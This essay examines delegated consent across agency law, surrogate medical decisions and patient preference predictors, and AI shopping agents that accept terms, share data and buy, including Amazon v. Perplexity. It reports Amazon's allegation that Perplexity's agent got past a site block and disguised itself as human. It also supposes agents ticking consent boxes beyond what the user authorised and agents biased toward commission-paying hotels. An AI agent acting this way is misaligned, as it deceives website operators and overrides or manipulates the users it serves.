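The rules on revocation also protect outsiders. According to the American Law Institute, a revocation takes effect when the delegate has notice of it, and apparent authority can continue until an outsider no longer has good reason to believe the delegate has authority. So if the landowner cancels by telephone, a buyer who doesn't know about the call may still be able to enforce a sale. Dougherty and Ichikawa, by contrast, think a person can revoke consent even if nobody understands the revocation. Their view is more plausible when the consent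 concerns a patient's body, because compensation is a poor substitute for stopping in time.

A delegate's actual authority also ends, even without any message from the principal, when changed circumstances should lead him to conclude that she would no longer agree. If someone discovers oil under Greenacre, the broker shouldn't sell it at the price of farmland, even if nobody has told him to stop.

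### Passing the task on and approving it afterwards

A delegate also needs authority to hand the work to someone else. Under the American Law Institute's rules, the delegate remains responsible to the principal for the actions of that person, called a subagent.

Someone whom a delegate recruits may work directly for the principal rather than as the delegate's subagent. In another of Kleinberger's examples, Naomi learns that her favourite guide, Yoram, will be unavailable when she visits Alaska. She asks him to hire someone similar and approves his suggestion of Dennis. Yoram tells Dennis he has been hired, and Dennis now works for Naomi. If Yoram had taken the job and sent Dennis in his place, Dennis would have been his subagent. Yoram would then have needed Naomi's permission and would have had to answer for Dennis's conduct. Either way, Yoram can't give Dennis more power over Naomi's affairs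 than she gave him, unless she has led others to believe that he has it.

A principal can also approve an unauthorised act after the event, which lawyers call ratification. DeMott's *Ratification* explains that the principal is then bound as if the delegate had actual authority when he acted. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for American federal courts, requires a conscious decision to approve, with full knowledge of the relevant events. If the broker sells the landowner's town house and she writes "well done" without knowing that the buyer is his brother, she hasn't ratified the sale.

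There also has to be a delegate, or at least someone who claimed to be one. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* reports a case in which a firm sent an unlawful text-message advertisement and the plaintiff argued that five other companies had ratified it. The court held that a company can't ratify an act by someone who wasn't acting as its agent.

Ratification backdates the legal effects of a decision, but it is doubtful whether it can backdate permission. If a surgeon removes a healthy appendix during another operation without asking, the patient may later be glad and give up any claim to damages. But the surgeon had no permission when cutting and could not have known that she would approve. She can forgive the wrong, but her approval came too late to prevent it. This matters less for the town house, because the landowner can still decide whether the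 sale goes ahead.

### Whose knowledge and will count

The landowner needs to know that her broker can sell her land and that the sale will bind her. She doesn't need to know the buyer's name or what is wrong with the drains, since she appointed the broker to deal with such things. Delegation would be pointless if she had to understand every detail of the deal herself. But the broker does have to understand the particular deal, because if neither of them did, nobody would have accepted its risks.

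American courts generally treat a principal as knowing whatever her delegate knows that matters to his task. If a buyer tells a landowner's broker that he plans to dig a quarry, the landowner can't later complain that the buyer hid the plan from her. Without this rule, people could avoid inconvenient knowledge by sending someone else to negotiate. The rule has exceptions for facts that the delegate has a duty to keep secret, such as another client's confidences, and for a delegate who secretly acts against his principal's interests. A buyer who bribes the broker to keep quiet about the quarry can't rely on the broker's knowledge, though a buyer who acted in good faith often can.

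When the buyer deceives the broker with a forged soil report, the consent fails for the same reason as in Bromwich and Millum's cases of fraudulent disclosure, even if the landowner knew that the soil was clean. Likewise, if the buyer threatens to burn down the broker's office, the broker's signature isn't a free decision, even though nobody has threatened the landowner.

The delegate, too, may mislead the principal. Suppose the broker wants to buy Greenacre himself. The American Law Institute's rules let the landowner agree to this conflict of interest only if the broker deals fairly with her and discloses every fact that he knows, or should know, would affect her judgment. He needn't disclose facts that she has told him she doesn't wish to know. Her agreement must also concern a specific transaction, or a type of transaction that she could expect in the ordinary course of their relationship,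 so she can't excuse him in advance from all disloyalty.

### Consents that nobody else can give

Agency law recognises that some acts cannot be delegated, and consent to sex is the clearest case. Bromwich and Millum discuss Donna Rayhons, who had severe dementia and lived in an Iowa nursing home. She "lit up" when her husband Henry visited, and he said she sometimes asked for sex. Her daughter was worried, the home's doctor judged that Donna could no longer consent, and the staff advised Henry against sex with her. After another resident reported that the couple had had sex, prosecutors charged Henry with sexual abuse. He was acquitted because the prosecutors couldn't prove that the sex had happened.

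A relative could have consented to an operation on Donna's behalf, but neither a relative nor her carers could have consented to sex for her. On Bromwich and Millum's two-part account of capacity, Donna could consent to sex herself if she could still value things, though her carers might have been entitled to prevent it for her own good.

One reason for the difference is that a patient with dementia might die of something treatable if nobody could consent to surgery for her, while no one needs sex in a comparable emergency. A deeper reason is that much of what makes sex acceptable is the willingness of the person taking part, which another person's agreement can't supply. An operation, by contrast, can be good for someone who is unconscious throughout. A competent adult could let a friend choose all her dates, but she would still have to agree to sex herself, and she could change her mind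 at any moment.

The power to give medical consent can be delegated, but it usually passes only after the patient has lost capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes rules that then pass it to the patient's advance directive, a document stating her wishes, or to a proxy. In ordinary agency, by contrast, a landowner must have capacity when her broker acts, and the broker's authority ends once he learns that she has permanently lost it. A written document can instead allow a delegate's authority to survive the loss of capacity or begin with it.

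The landowner needs a broker because she will be away, but a patient is always present at her own operation, so her doctors can ask her as long as she has capacity. Asking is a small burden compared with what they are about to do to her body, and it lets her stop them if she changes her mind.

Some patients with capacity would rather not choose. In *Scaffolding informed consent*, Wilkinson and Levy (2024) discuss the "appointed fiduciary" model, in which a patient tells the doctor to do whatever he thinks best. They think this can support the patient's autonomy, because people often rely on others to work out what their own values require. She is probably giving a broad consent of her own rather than giving up the power to consent, since she can still interrupt. But the doctor is choosing the treatment as well as providing it. Like a broker who wants to buy his client's land, he should at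 least tell her if he stands to gain from one of the options.

### How well surrogates know what patients want

A surrogate is anyone who decides for a patient who lacks capacity. If the patient has not chosen a proxy, most American states assign a relative from a ranked list. That relative's authority comes from the law rather than from the patient.

Surrogates in the United States generally have to use substituted judgment, making the decision the patient would have made. As *Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out, this combines a factual question, what the patient would have decided, with the moral claim that others should act on the answer. The main alternative is the best-interests standard, which asks what would be best for the patient. The two standards can conflict. A surrogate for an unconscious Jehovah's Witness might think a transfusion is best for the patient but be certain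 that the patient would have refused it.

Surrogates are often wrong about what the patient would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said what they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a major stroke, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than relatives the law would have assigned, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, accuracy in the same review was 79% for scenarios involving the patient's current health but 58% for dementia.

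Later work found similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review, found a median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. In two of its studies, both from the 1990s, surrogates did better after hearing the patient's views, so conversation may help more than the 2006 review suggests. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) studied 667 older people in Switzerland. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's treatment wishes rather well or very well, but 27% were wrong about whether their partner would want resuscitation.

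Even these figures can overstate surrogates' accuracy. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patient-surrogate pairs considered a stroke that doctors could treat with a clot-dissolving drug. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" for every patient would have been right 97.5% of the time. Surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused.

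Researchers allow for this with a statistic called kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that there could have been:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates said yes, so their answers would match about 95.1% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. Surrogates were least useful to patients with unusual wishes, who most needed a surrogate who knew them.

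A surrogate's decision can differ from what the patient would have chosen even when the surrogate hasn't misjudged the patient's wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people wanted to respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Those surrogates were closer to the best-interests standard, and some patients may have chosen them for that reason. If chosen proxies predict patients' wishes no better than assigned relatives do, accuracy is a weak argument for letting patients choose. A better argument is that the patient has authorised the chosen proxy.

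### Predicting the patient's answer

Shalowitz and colleagues also compared surrogates' predictions with those of a crude rule. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%, although the rule used no information about the individual patient. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested refining the rule with survey data on how wishes vary with characteristics such as age and religion. Annette Rid and David Wendler later developed this idea into the patient preference predictor.

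Critics objected to basing a decision about one person on what similar people want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) takes up this objection with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A survey might show that most young women like her would not want it to, but S might be an exception.

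Earp and colleagues propose further training a language model on material about S, such as her emails, medical records and any answers she gave to questions about treatment. The model would estimate what she would want, how strongly she would want it, and how much say she would want her family to have.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that no one has formally tested a full version of this system, but there are two partial tests. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether they would want resuscitation. One model used only demographic data, another used information hospitals usually have, and a third added more about personal preferences. All three predicted better than people's partners did, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%. In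 Meier and colleagues' smaller sample from the same survey, 63% wanted resuscitation, so the best model was modestly more accurate than always predicting "yes", which would have been right about 63% of the time.

In the other test, *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues created 50 synthetic patients from the real answers of people who had had cancer. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices between two treatments, GPT-4 predicted 20 others with 70.5% accuracy. With only five examples, its accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may need fewer examples, but most patients have never answered five such questions.

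It is also hard to tell whether a prediction is correct. Earp and colleagues point out that a patient who lacks capacity can't confirm it, and one who recovers may have changed her mind because of the illness. Researchers therefore have to compare predictions with competent people's answers about imagined situations. *Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that no hospital or clinic had adopted a predictor 18 years after the first proposal.

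### Hypothetical and actual consent

The main philosophical objection to treating a prediction as a decision is that the person hasn't made the decision. Even if a predictor that was right 99% of the time indicated that S would refuse further tube feeding, she would not actually have refused it. Hypothetical consent, meaning what someone would have agreed to if asked, is evidence of what she wants, whereas actual consent is an act that changes what others may do to her. If a man takes his neighbour's ladder while she is at home, she can complain that he should have asked, even if he knew she would say yes.

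The difference between predicting what a patient would want and having the patient's consent is clearest when the patient refuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that patients might refuse treatments that highly reliable algorithms predict they would be glad to have had. If such a prediction amounted to consent, a doctor could operate on a competent patient who was telling the doctor to stop.

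Some critics think a predictor also fails to respect a patient because it doesn't understand her reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that it could point to relevant evidence, such as an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live without being able to communicate. His family could then judge how much weight to give it. This seems to answer the worry about reasons well, but the email is still only evidence unless he meant it as an instruction.

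Defenders of the predictor can best reply by accepting that evidence is not authorisation and pointing out that S, unlike the neighbour, can't be asked. Whether her doctors continue the feeding or stop it, they will act without her present consent. Somebody else has to decide, and that person's authority comes from the law or from an earlier appointment by the patient. The prediction only helps that person use the authority well. Earp and colleagues mostly propose the predictor as an aid to surrogates, and using it this way doesn't involve treating its output as anyone's consent. If the objection ruled out this use, it would also rule out human surrogates, because a husband who correctly guesses his wife's wishes has not obtained her consent by doing so.

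In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) suggest using predictions in best-interests decisions instead. This avoids the objection more completely, because a patient's likely preferences then count as evidence of what would be good for her, and nobody has to present the result as her own decision.

The reply succeeds, but it limits what a predictor can do. A prediction might persuade S's husband or her parents, but it can't determine which of them has the final say. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of predictors, but a common view was that surrogates should control how decisions are made. Some also feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny patients expensive care. That fear is reasonable because a hospital that saves money when a patient is predicted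 to refuse care has the same kind of conflict of interest as the broker who wants Greenacre for himself.

A patient can turn a prediction into something closer to consent if she acts while she still has capacity. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people state in an advance directive whether they would prefer a surrogate or a predictor to guide their treatment. A patient who chooses the predictor has actually authorized its use, but her authorization is valid only if she understands roughly how the predictor works and how often it is wrong. Earp and colleagues welcome another proposal, in which the software drafts an advance directive for her to correct and approve.

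Working with such software may also change what people want. For *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI proxy by responding to its decisions in five medical scenarios. Two of them disagreed with the proxy and then revised their stated preferences. They may have thought more carefully about what mattered to them or deferred to the software. A doctor who later read their signed directives could not tell which.

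## The law on AI agents that accept terms, share data and buy

Leila asks an AI agent to book her a week in Athens with refundable flights, for no more than $1,500. The agent finds a package on a travel website and clicks "I agree" to the site's terms, which include an arbitration clause requiring any dispute to be decided by a private arbitrator rather than a court. The agent also ticks a box that lets the site share her details with "selected partners", and it pays with her card. Leila sees nothing until the confirmation email arrives.

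Leila's agent makes commitments itself, whereas a patient preference predictor advises someone who makes the decision. Leila has to find out whether she owes the money, whether she can still go to court, and who may have her data. The travel site may also have a complaint if it doesn't allow AI agents.

### Terms that nobody has read

The main American law on such bookings is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which dates from 1999, long before AI agents. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it. Section 14 covers programs that deal with each other. Under Maine's version, the Maine Legislature's *§9414. Automated transaction*, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. So Leila can't get out of the booking just because she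 never saw the terms.

The Act's drafters reasoned that the intention a contract needs comes from how people program and use the machine. In one of their examples, a company sets a computer to order goods when its inventory data fall within certain limits. The order counts as the company's own act, though no employee looked at it. This reasoning makes good sense when the company chose the limits itself and is less convincing when an agent picks the seller, the price and the terms, but section 14 makes no exception for such agents.

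Under section 14, ordinary contract law still determines what the contract contains, so not every term is binding. American courts usually ask whether a website gave reasonable notice of its terms and whether the customer did something to show agreement. These tests are built around a human reader. A pale grey link at the bottom of a page may be poor notice to Leila, but an agent that reads the page's code can find it as easily as a headline. It would be odd if a site could hide its terms from people and then enforce them because software had found them. Courts would do better to ask what Leila would have noticed, since she is the one who loses access to a court.

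Even if the notice was clear, it is doubtful that anyone consented to the arbitration clause. The owner of Greenacre didn't need to know about the drains because her broker did. But Leila didn't know about the clause, and unless the agent's processing of the text counts as understanding, nobody accepted the clause's risks. Like apparent authority, section 14 makes more sense as a rule about who bears a loss than as a rule about consent. That is a good reason to hold Leila to the price, but a weaker one to hold her to the arbitration clause, which the site wrote for its own benefit.

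The Act also has a rule on errors, in section 10, but it does little for people who use agents. Suppose Leila books on the site herself and types 11 travellers instead of 1. If the site's system gave her no chance to catch the error, she can cancel, as long as she

1. promptly tells the site about the error and that she didn't mean to be bound;
2. takes reasonable steps to return or destroy what she received; and
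3. hasn't used it or benefited from it.

If her agent types 11, she can't use this rule, because it covers only errors that individuals make. She has to rely on the general law of mistake, where it can matter whether the site had reason to know something was wrong. Section 10 also gives sites a reason to show a confirmation screen, because a customer who was shown one can't use the rule. The screen helps a person who reads it, but an agent that has misunderstood Leila will probably confirm its own mistake.

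### When the agent does something unexpected

In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. It is a template that has legal force only where a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute what an automated system does. If they haven't, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and that person can't reject the attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. To identify the user, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Most of these factors suggest that Leila is the user, although the agent's provider may control more of the settings than she does.

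Attribution doesn't settle what Leila owes. An optional provision, Article 8, stops the other party from relying on an automated action if

1. the person to whom the law attributes it could not reasonably have expected it; and
2. the other party knew, or should have known, that this person did not expect it.

Suppose the agent books Leila on two flights to Athens that leave at the same time. She could hardly have expected this, and an airline with both bookings in her name should realise that something has gone wrong. If the agent instead buys one non-refundable ticket, Leila may be just as surprised, but the airline has no way of knowing that she didn't expect it. The first condition may become harder to meet as people learn what mistakes agents commonly make, because a court could then say that Leila should have expected the mistake.

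European law also starts from the premise that software is not a person. Rida (2025) explains in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* that an AI agent is a technical means of expressing someone's will, and applies the ordinary rules on actual and apparent authority to what the agent does. Mistake, fraud and duress can still invalidate the contract. EU consumer law's list of potentially unfair terms also includes clauses that force consumers into arbitration, so this clause might not bind Leila even if she had clicked "I agree" herself.

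### Tool or representative?

These rules draw on two views of the agent. In one, it is a tool, like an elaborate order form, and whatever it sends comes from Leila. In the other, it is a representative, like the broker who sold Greenacre, and Leila's instructions limit what it can do in her name. The two views seem to conflict most when the agent ignores its instructions, for example by paying $1,900 for a package with non-refundable flights.

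| | Agent as tool | Agent as representative |
|---|---|---|
| The seller couldn't see Leila's limit | She is bound. | She is usually bound, because giving the agent her card and login created apparent authority. |
| The seller could see the limit | She is bound unless the law of mistake, or a rule like Article 8, releases her. | She is not bound. |
| Leila learns the price and travels anyway | She is bound. | She is bound, because she has ratified the purchase. |
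| Who answers to Leila for the extra cost | The provider, if the agent was faulty or the provider broke its contract with her. | The representative, for disobeying her. |

Under either theory, the outcome depends heavily on whether the seller could see the limit. Rida describes a European system that could make such limits visible. Under the EU's revised digital identity rules, a person's digital wallet can carry an attestation that someone may spend, say, up to €100 on her behalf, and a merchant can check it online. A merchant who saw a limit of $1,500 and took $1,900 would have a poor case under either theory.

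The representative theory is hard to apply in the last row. A broker who disobeys his client has to compensate her, but software has no money and nobody can sue it. Stern and Greenwood suggest in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that although the program can't be Leila's legal agent, the company that operates it might be. To decide, a court would look at the terms she accepted, how she set the program up, and what the company had led sellers to believe. If the company is her legal agent, it has to follow her instructions.

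The two theories are compatible because they answer different questions. The tool theory explains why an honest seller can keep Leila's $1,900. Treating the provider as her representative explains why she should be able to recover the loss from the provider, whose product ignored her limit. Rida reaches a similar result on different legal grounds, since European users can claim against the provider under their contract or, if there is damage, under product liability rules that now cover software.

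### The data-sharing box

If EU law applies to the booking, the GDPR treats the ticked box differently from the price. The site doesn't need Leila's consent to give her name to the airline, because it can't provide the flight otherwise. But it usually needs her consent to pass her details to partners for advertising. That consent must be a specific, informed and unambiguous sign of her own wishes, and the site must be able to prove she gave it.

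On one view, the agent can be Leila's legal proxy. People can let representatives sell their land, so they should arguably be able to let one tick a consent box. Under the GDPR's recitals, choosing technical settings can also be a way to consent, which suggests that a person needn't click separately on every website. The agent's tick would then be Leila's consent, as long as she had authorised it.

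The opposing view is that the agent may only support Leila's decision. It can read the privacy notice, summarise it and recommend an answer, but she has to consent herself. This matches the lowest of Rida's four levels of delegation, where the agent fills the shopping cart and the user confirms the order. The main argument is that informed consent requires someone who understands the consequences. If Leila doesn't know who the partners are, the fact that a program has processed their names hardly makes her consent informed.

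Whether the tick is valid consent depends largely on what Leila told the agent. If she said only "book me a week in Athens", she authorised nothing beyond what the booking required, so the tick doesn't reflect her consent. If she said "accept whatever gets me the lowest price", and the site offers a discount for sharing data, she arguably authorised the tick. But her consent still isn't specific or informed, because she doesn't know what the partners will do with her details. If she said that hotels she books may use her email address to send her offers, and that nobody else may, a tick that allows exactly this could well be valid, because she has already made the decision and the agent is only applying it.

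So the proxy view is right that someone else can click, but the agent can't supply a decision that Leila hasn't made. In practice, the two views differ mainly over whether she can decide in advance or has to wait until she sees the request. Deciding in advance seems acceptable for an email address. It is riskier for a request for wheelchair assistance or a kosher meal, which may reveal her health or religion. If a site wants to rely on consent to use such information, the GDPR requires the consent to be explicit.

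The site usually can't see what Leila told her agent, so the agent's tick is as ambiguous as the pre-ticked box in *Planet49*. It may express her wishes, or the agent may tick every box to finish the task. This uncertainty tends to help the seller in contract law, but under the GDPR it counts against the site, which must prove that she consented. The same checkout can therefore bind Leila to pay without giving the site permission to share her data.

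A machine-readable consent signal would be a simpler way to communicate such decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, requiring websites to respect choices that people express automatically, for instance through their browsers. The proposal, which exempted media companies, needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments to become law. In their 2020 guidelines on consent, European data protection authorities wanted browser settings to let people choose separately for each purpose and to name the organisations that would use the data. The guidelines don't deal with AI agents, but the same standard would rule out a general instruction to accept everything.

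Signals work better for refusal than for consent. California already requires many businesses to honour a browser signal that opts a person out of the sale of their data. The signal needn't name every company or purpose, because someone can sensibly refuse them all without knowing what they are. An agent that declines every optional box therefore carries much less legal risk than one that accepts them.

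### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Leila's permission may also not be enough to let the agent use the website. The leading dispute about this concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity whose built-in assistant can search and buy on Amazon for users.

Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version that got round it within 24 hours (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba wrote to Perplexity's chief executive, accusing the company of refusing to operate transparently and demanding that it stop (Kaba 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued a few days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

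In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco, Maxine Chesney, granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is under way. According to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* (2026), she found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered users' password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation. The users had given permission, but she reasoned that their permission could not replace Amazon's.

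This reasoning goes back to *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures collected people's Facebook data with their permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, compared the company to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun into the bank. The bank can throw him out, and his friend's permission doesn't entitle him to come back.

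The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that Perplexity also had to destroy the data it had obtained. Chesney gave Perplexity seven days to ask the appeals court for help. The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction on 30 March for the duration of the appeal, according to Kaizen (2026).

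*When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* criticised the injunction because the court had not asked whether Comet was more like a browser or like a human assistant with borrowed login details. The appeal judges did consider this question at the hearing. According to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

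On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Its decision depended on how the assistant works, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's own machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back the next instruction. The browser then communicates with Amazon. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person. The court held that this person was the user, that the assistant was only a tool, and that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers.

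McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the ruling is narrow. The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the legal scholar Eric Goldman warns that a provider which does more of the work itself may cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become responsible. A provider that runs the agent's browser on its own servers might well have crossed that line, even if Leila couldn't tell where the browser was running.

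Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. In an amended complaint of 21 September, it accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

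The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Shoppers who sent Muse to the site saw a notice saying that unauthorised agents violate the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

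### Is there a right to send an agent?

In a statement quoted by Customer Experience Dive, Perplexity says that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor". The Ninth Circuit held that the user was the one accessing the site, but it didn't recognise any right to hire labor, and it noted that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service.

If the travel site's terms forbid AI agents, Leila's agent may have broken them by accepting them. The site could then try to hold her responsible for breaking a rule she has never seen.

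The best argument for a right to delegate access is that the agent does only what its user is already entitled to do. Amazon lets Leila search its store, compare prices and buy. If she can ask her brother to do this for her, it is hard to see why she can't ask a program, especially if a disability makes the website difficult for her to use. Letting stores exclude all other assistants might also leave shoppers with only those that work for the seller, and Rida notes that Amazon is experimenting with its own. The Ninth Circuit gave some weight to this kind of concern when it said the injunction would impair consumer choice.

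The argument against is that Leila can't give away a permission that isn't hers. Amazon has let her in, but as with a house, letting one person in doesn't let in whoever she brings. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it says respect the decisions of the restaurants and airlines they deal with. It also has practical reasons to want a say in which agents use its site, since agents may handle customers' passwords and a website's operator has to be able to keep out hostile programs.

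The house comparison is imperfect because Amazon invites the public in to buy things. A shop that admits everyone needs a better reason to turn away a customer's assistant than a homeowner needs to turn away a guest's friend. The comparison with a brother is also imperfect, because he makes a purchase now and then, whereas a company like Perplexity could send agents for a huge number of people at once. Goldman thinks there are no easy answers. If courts enforced every ban, people would have to check whether they are allowed on each website they visit, but it is also hard to say why the law should ignore a clear refusal.

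The case for requiring AI agents to identify themselves is much stronger than the case for either side's full position. Amazon alleges that Comet disguised its automated browsing as human activity, which Perplexity disputes. If Amazon is right, Perplexity knew that Amazon would refuse an AI agent and hid that it was sending one. On the view defended earlier, lying to get permission that one expects to be refused normally invalidates the permission. This applies even if Amazon ought to let agents in. A sensible rule would require agents to identify themselves, let websites set reasonable security conditions, and require a website to give a reason beyond its own sales before excluding agents altogether.

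### Whose side the agent is on

Suppose two hotels in Athens would suit Leila equally well, and one of them pays the AI agent's provider a 15% commission. If the AI agent is just a tool, the provider owes her only what their contract and consumer law require. If the provider is her legal agent, it has a fiduciary duty to act in her interests and avoid conflicts of interest.

Companies can try to choose which legal duties they owe their customers. Stern and Greenwood suggest that a provider might set itself up as an independent contractor to avoid fiduciary duties, or accept some of them because customers will trust it more. It could also pay another firm to act as the customer's legal agent, much as some payment companies take on part of a seller's liability. But the label in the contract shouldn't decide which duties apply. If a company advertises an assistant that acts for its users and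 then lets it spend their money, it has invited the trust that fiduciary duties are meant to protect.

By stating in its terms only that it "may receive commissions", the provider discloses far less than the broker who wanted Greenacre for himself had to. Leila can learn from this that some bookings earn the provider money, but not whether this one does or how much. Human travel agents might find it tedious to disclose every commission, but an AI agent can easily show each hotel's commission next to its price. It can also follow an instruction to ignore commissions, if the provider lets it.

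Disclosure won't expose all manipulation. A provider could adjust its agent over time to increase revenue per booking, and end up with an agent that describes the more profitable hotels a little more warmly. Even if every sentence were true and nobody had planned the bias, this would still be manipulation on Klenk's account. Rida argues that courts should examine the "loyalty of the design" and how the companies behind it behave. Courts would then need to know what the provider rewarded the agent for, since Leila's records would show only a series of reasonable recommendations.

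The provider's disloyalty doesn't automatically undo the booking. A hotel that knew nothing about the commission can usually keep Leila's money, and she can complain to the provider. A hotel that secretly paid to be chosen is more like the buyer who bribed the broker. It helped corrupt the decision, so it shouldn't be able to rely on the agent's click as her consent.

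## Permission systems for AI agents and how they fail

Leila told her agent to spend no more than $1,500, but the travel site could not see that limit. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose a way to turn such an instruction into something a website can check. The website should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted what the agent is trying to do.

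### From an instruction to a credential

The proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two standards that already let people sign in to one website with an account from another, or let a calendar app read their flight bookings. An identity provider, such as Google, vouches for the user. For Leila, it would work like this:

1. She logs in to the identity provider, which issues an ID token, a signed record of who she is.
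2. She registers her agent with the provider, or the company behind the agent does so in the background. The agent gets its own ID token, which can also list its capabilities and limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to both ID tokens. It sets out what the agent may do and when the permission ends, or where to check whether she has revoked it. It can also include a summary of her goal and an address for logs.
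4. The agent presents these tokens to the travel site. The site checks that the ID tokens and her signature are genuine and that the request falls within the permission.
5. The site can log what the agent does, so that Leila or an auditor can later compare its actions with the permission.

A site that has checked the token has less reason to rely on apparent authority, because it knows what Leila actually granted.

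Writing a permission for an AI agent is harder than checking it. Ordinary software can reliably enforce rules about resources, such as which folders an agent may read or which websites it may visit. Permissions for tasks are harder to write because tasks have vaguer boundaries. The instruction "refundable flights only" becomes a precise rule if the airline labels its fares, but "a hotel that isn't too touristy" does not.

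South and colleagues therefore suggest that users describe their limits in plain language. A language model translates the description into formal rules, and the user checks them. The model may mistranslate, though, and users are more likely to miss an error when the rules are long. Users may also have to sign in separately for every service, and the identity provider can learn which services their agents visit.

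### Why permission to enter doesn't settle the terms

Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorization establishes what they may do. Neither establishes which terms they have agreed to.

*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) gives the example of an agent that analyses data for other agents. A calling agent may have a valid identity and permission to use the analysis tool, but an OAuth permission only settles whether the call may go ahead. The service's terms determine whether the calling agent may keep the results after the session, combine them with other customers' results, or pass them to a third agent, and those terms may change after the user has granted the permission.

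Websites usually deal with this by recording that someone accepted the terms. Kadaboina once built such a system for a consumer technology company. It stored which version each user had clicked to accept, but not what they had understood, and the median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen.

Anumati, which is Sanskrit for "consent", would replace this with three kinds of record:

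- A policy document divides the service's terms into separate permissions, prohibitions and obligations.
- A consent record lists, for every clause, whether the calling agent understood it and whether it disputes it. The service has to block any function governed by a disputed clause, but it can still offer the rest.
- An adherence event records which clause the agent checked before an action, what it decided and why.

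In a demonstration, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted terms that prohibited combining user data for behavioural profiling, then attempted two analyses. The software blocked the one whose stated purpose was profiling and allowed the one whose stated purpose was statistical analysis.

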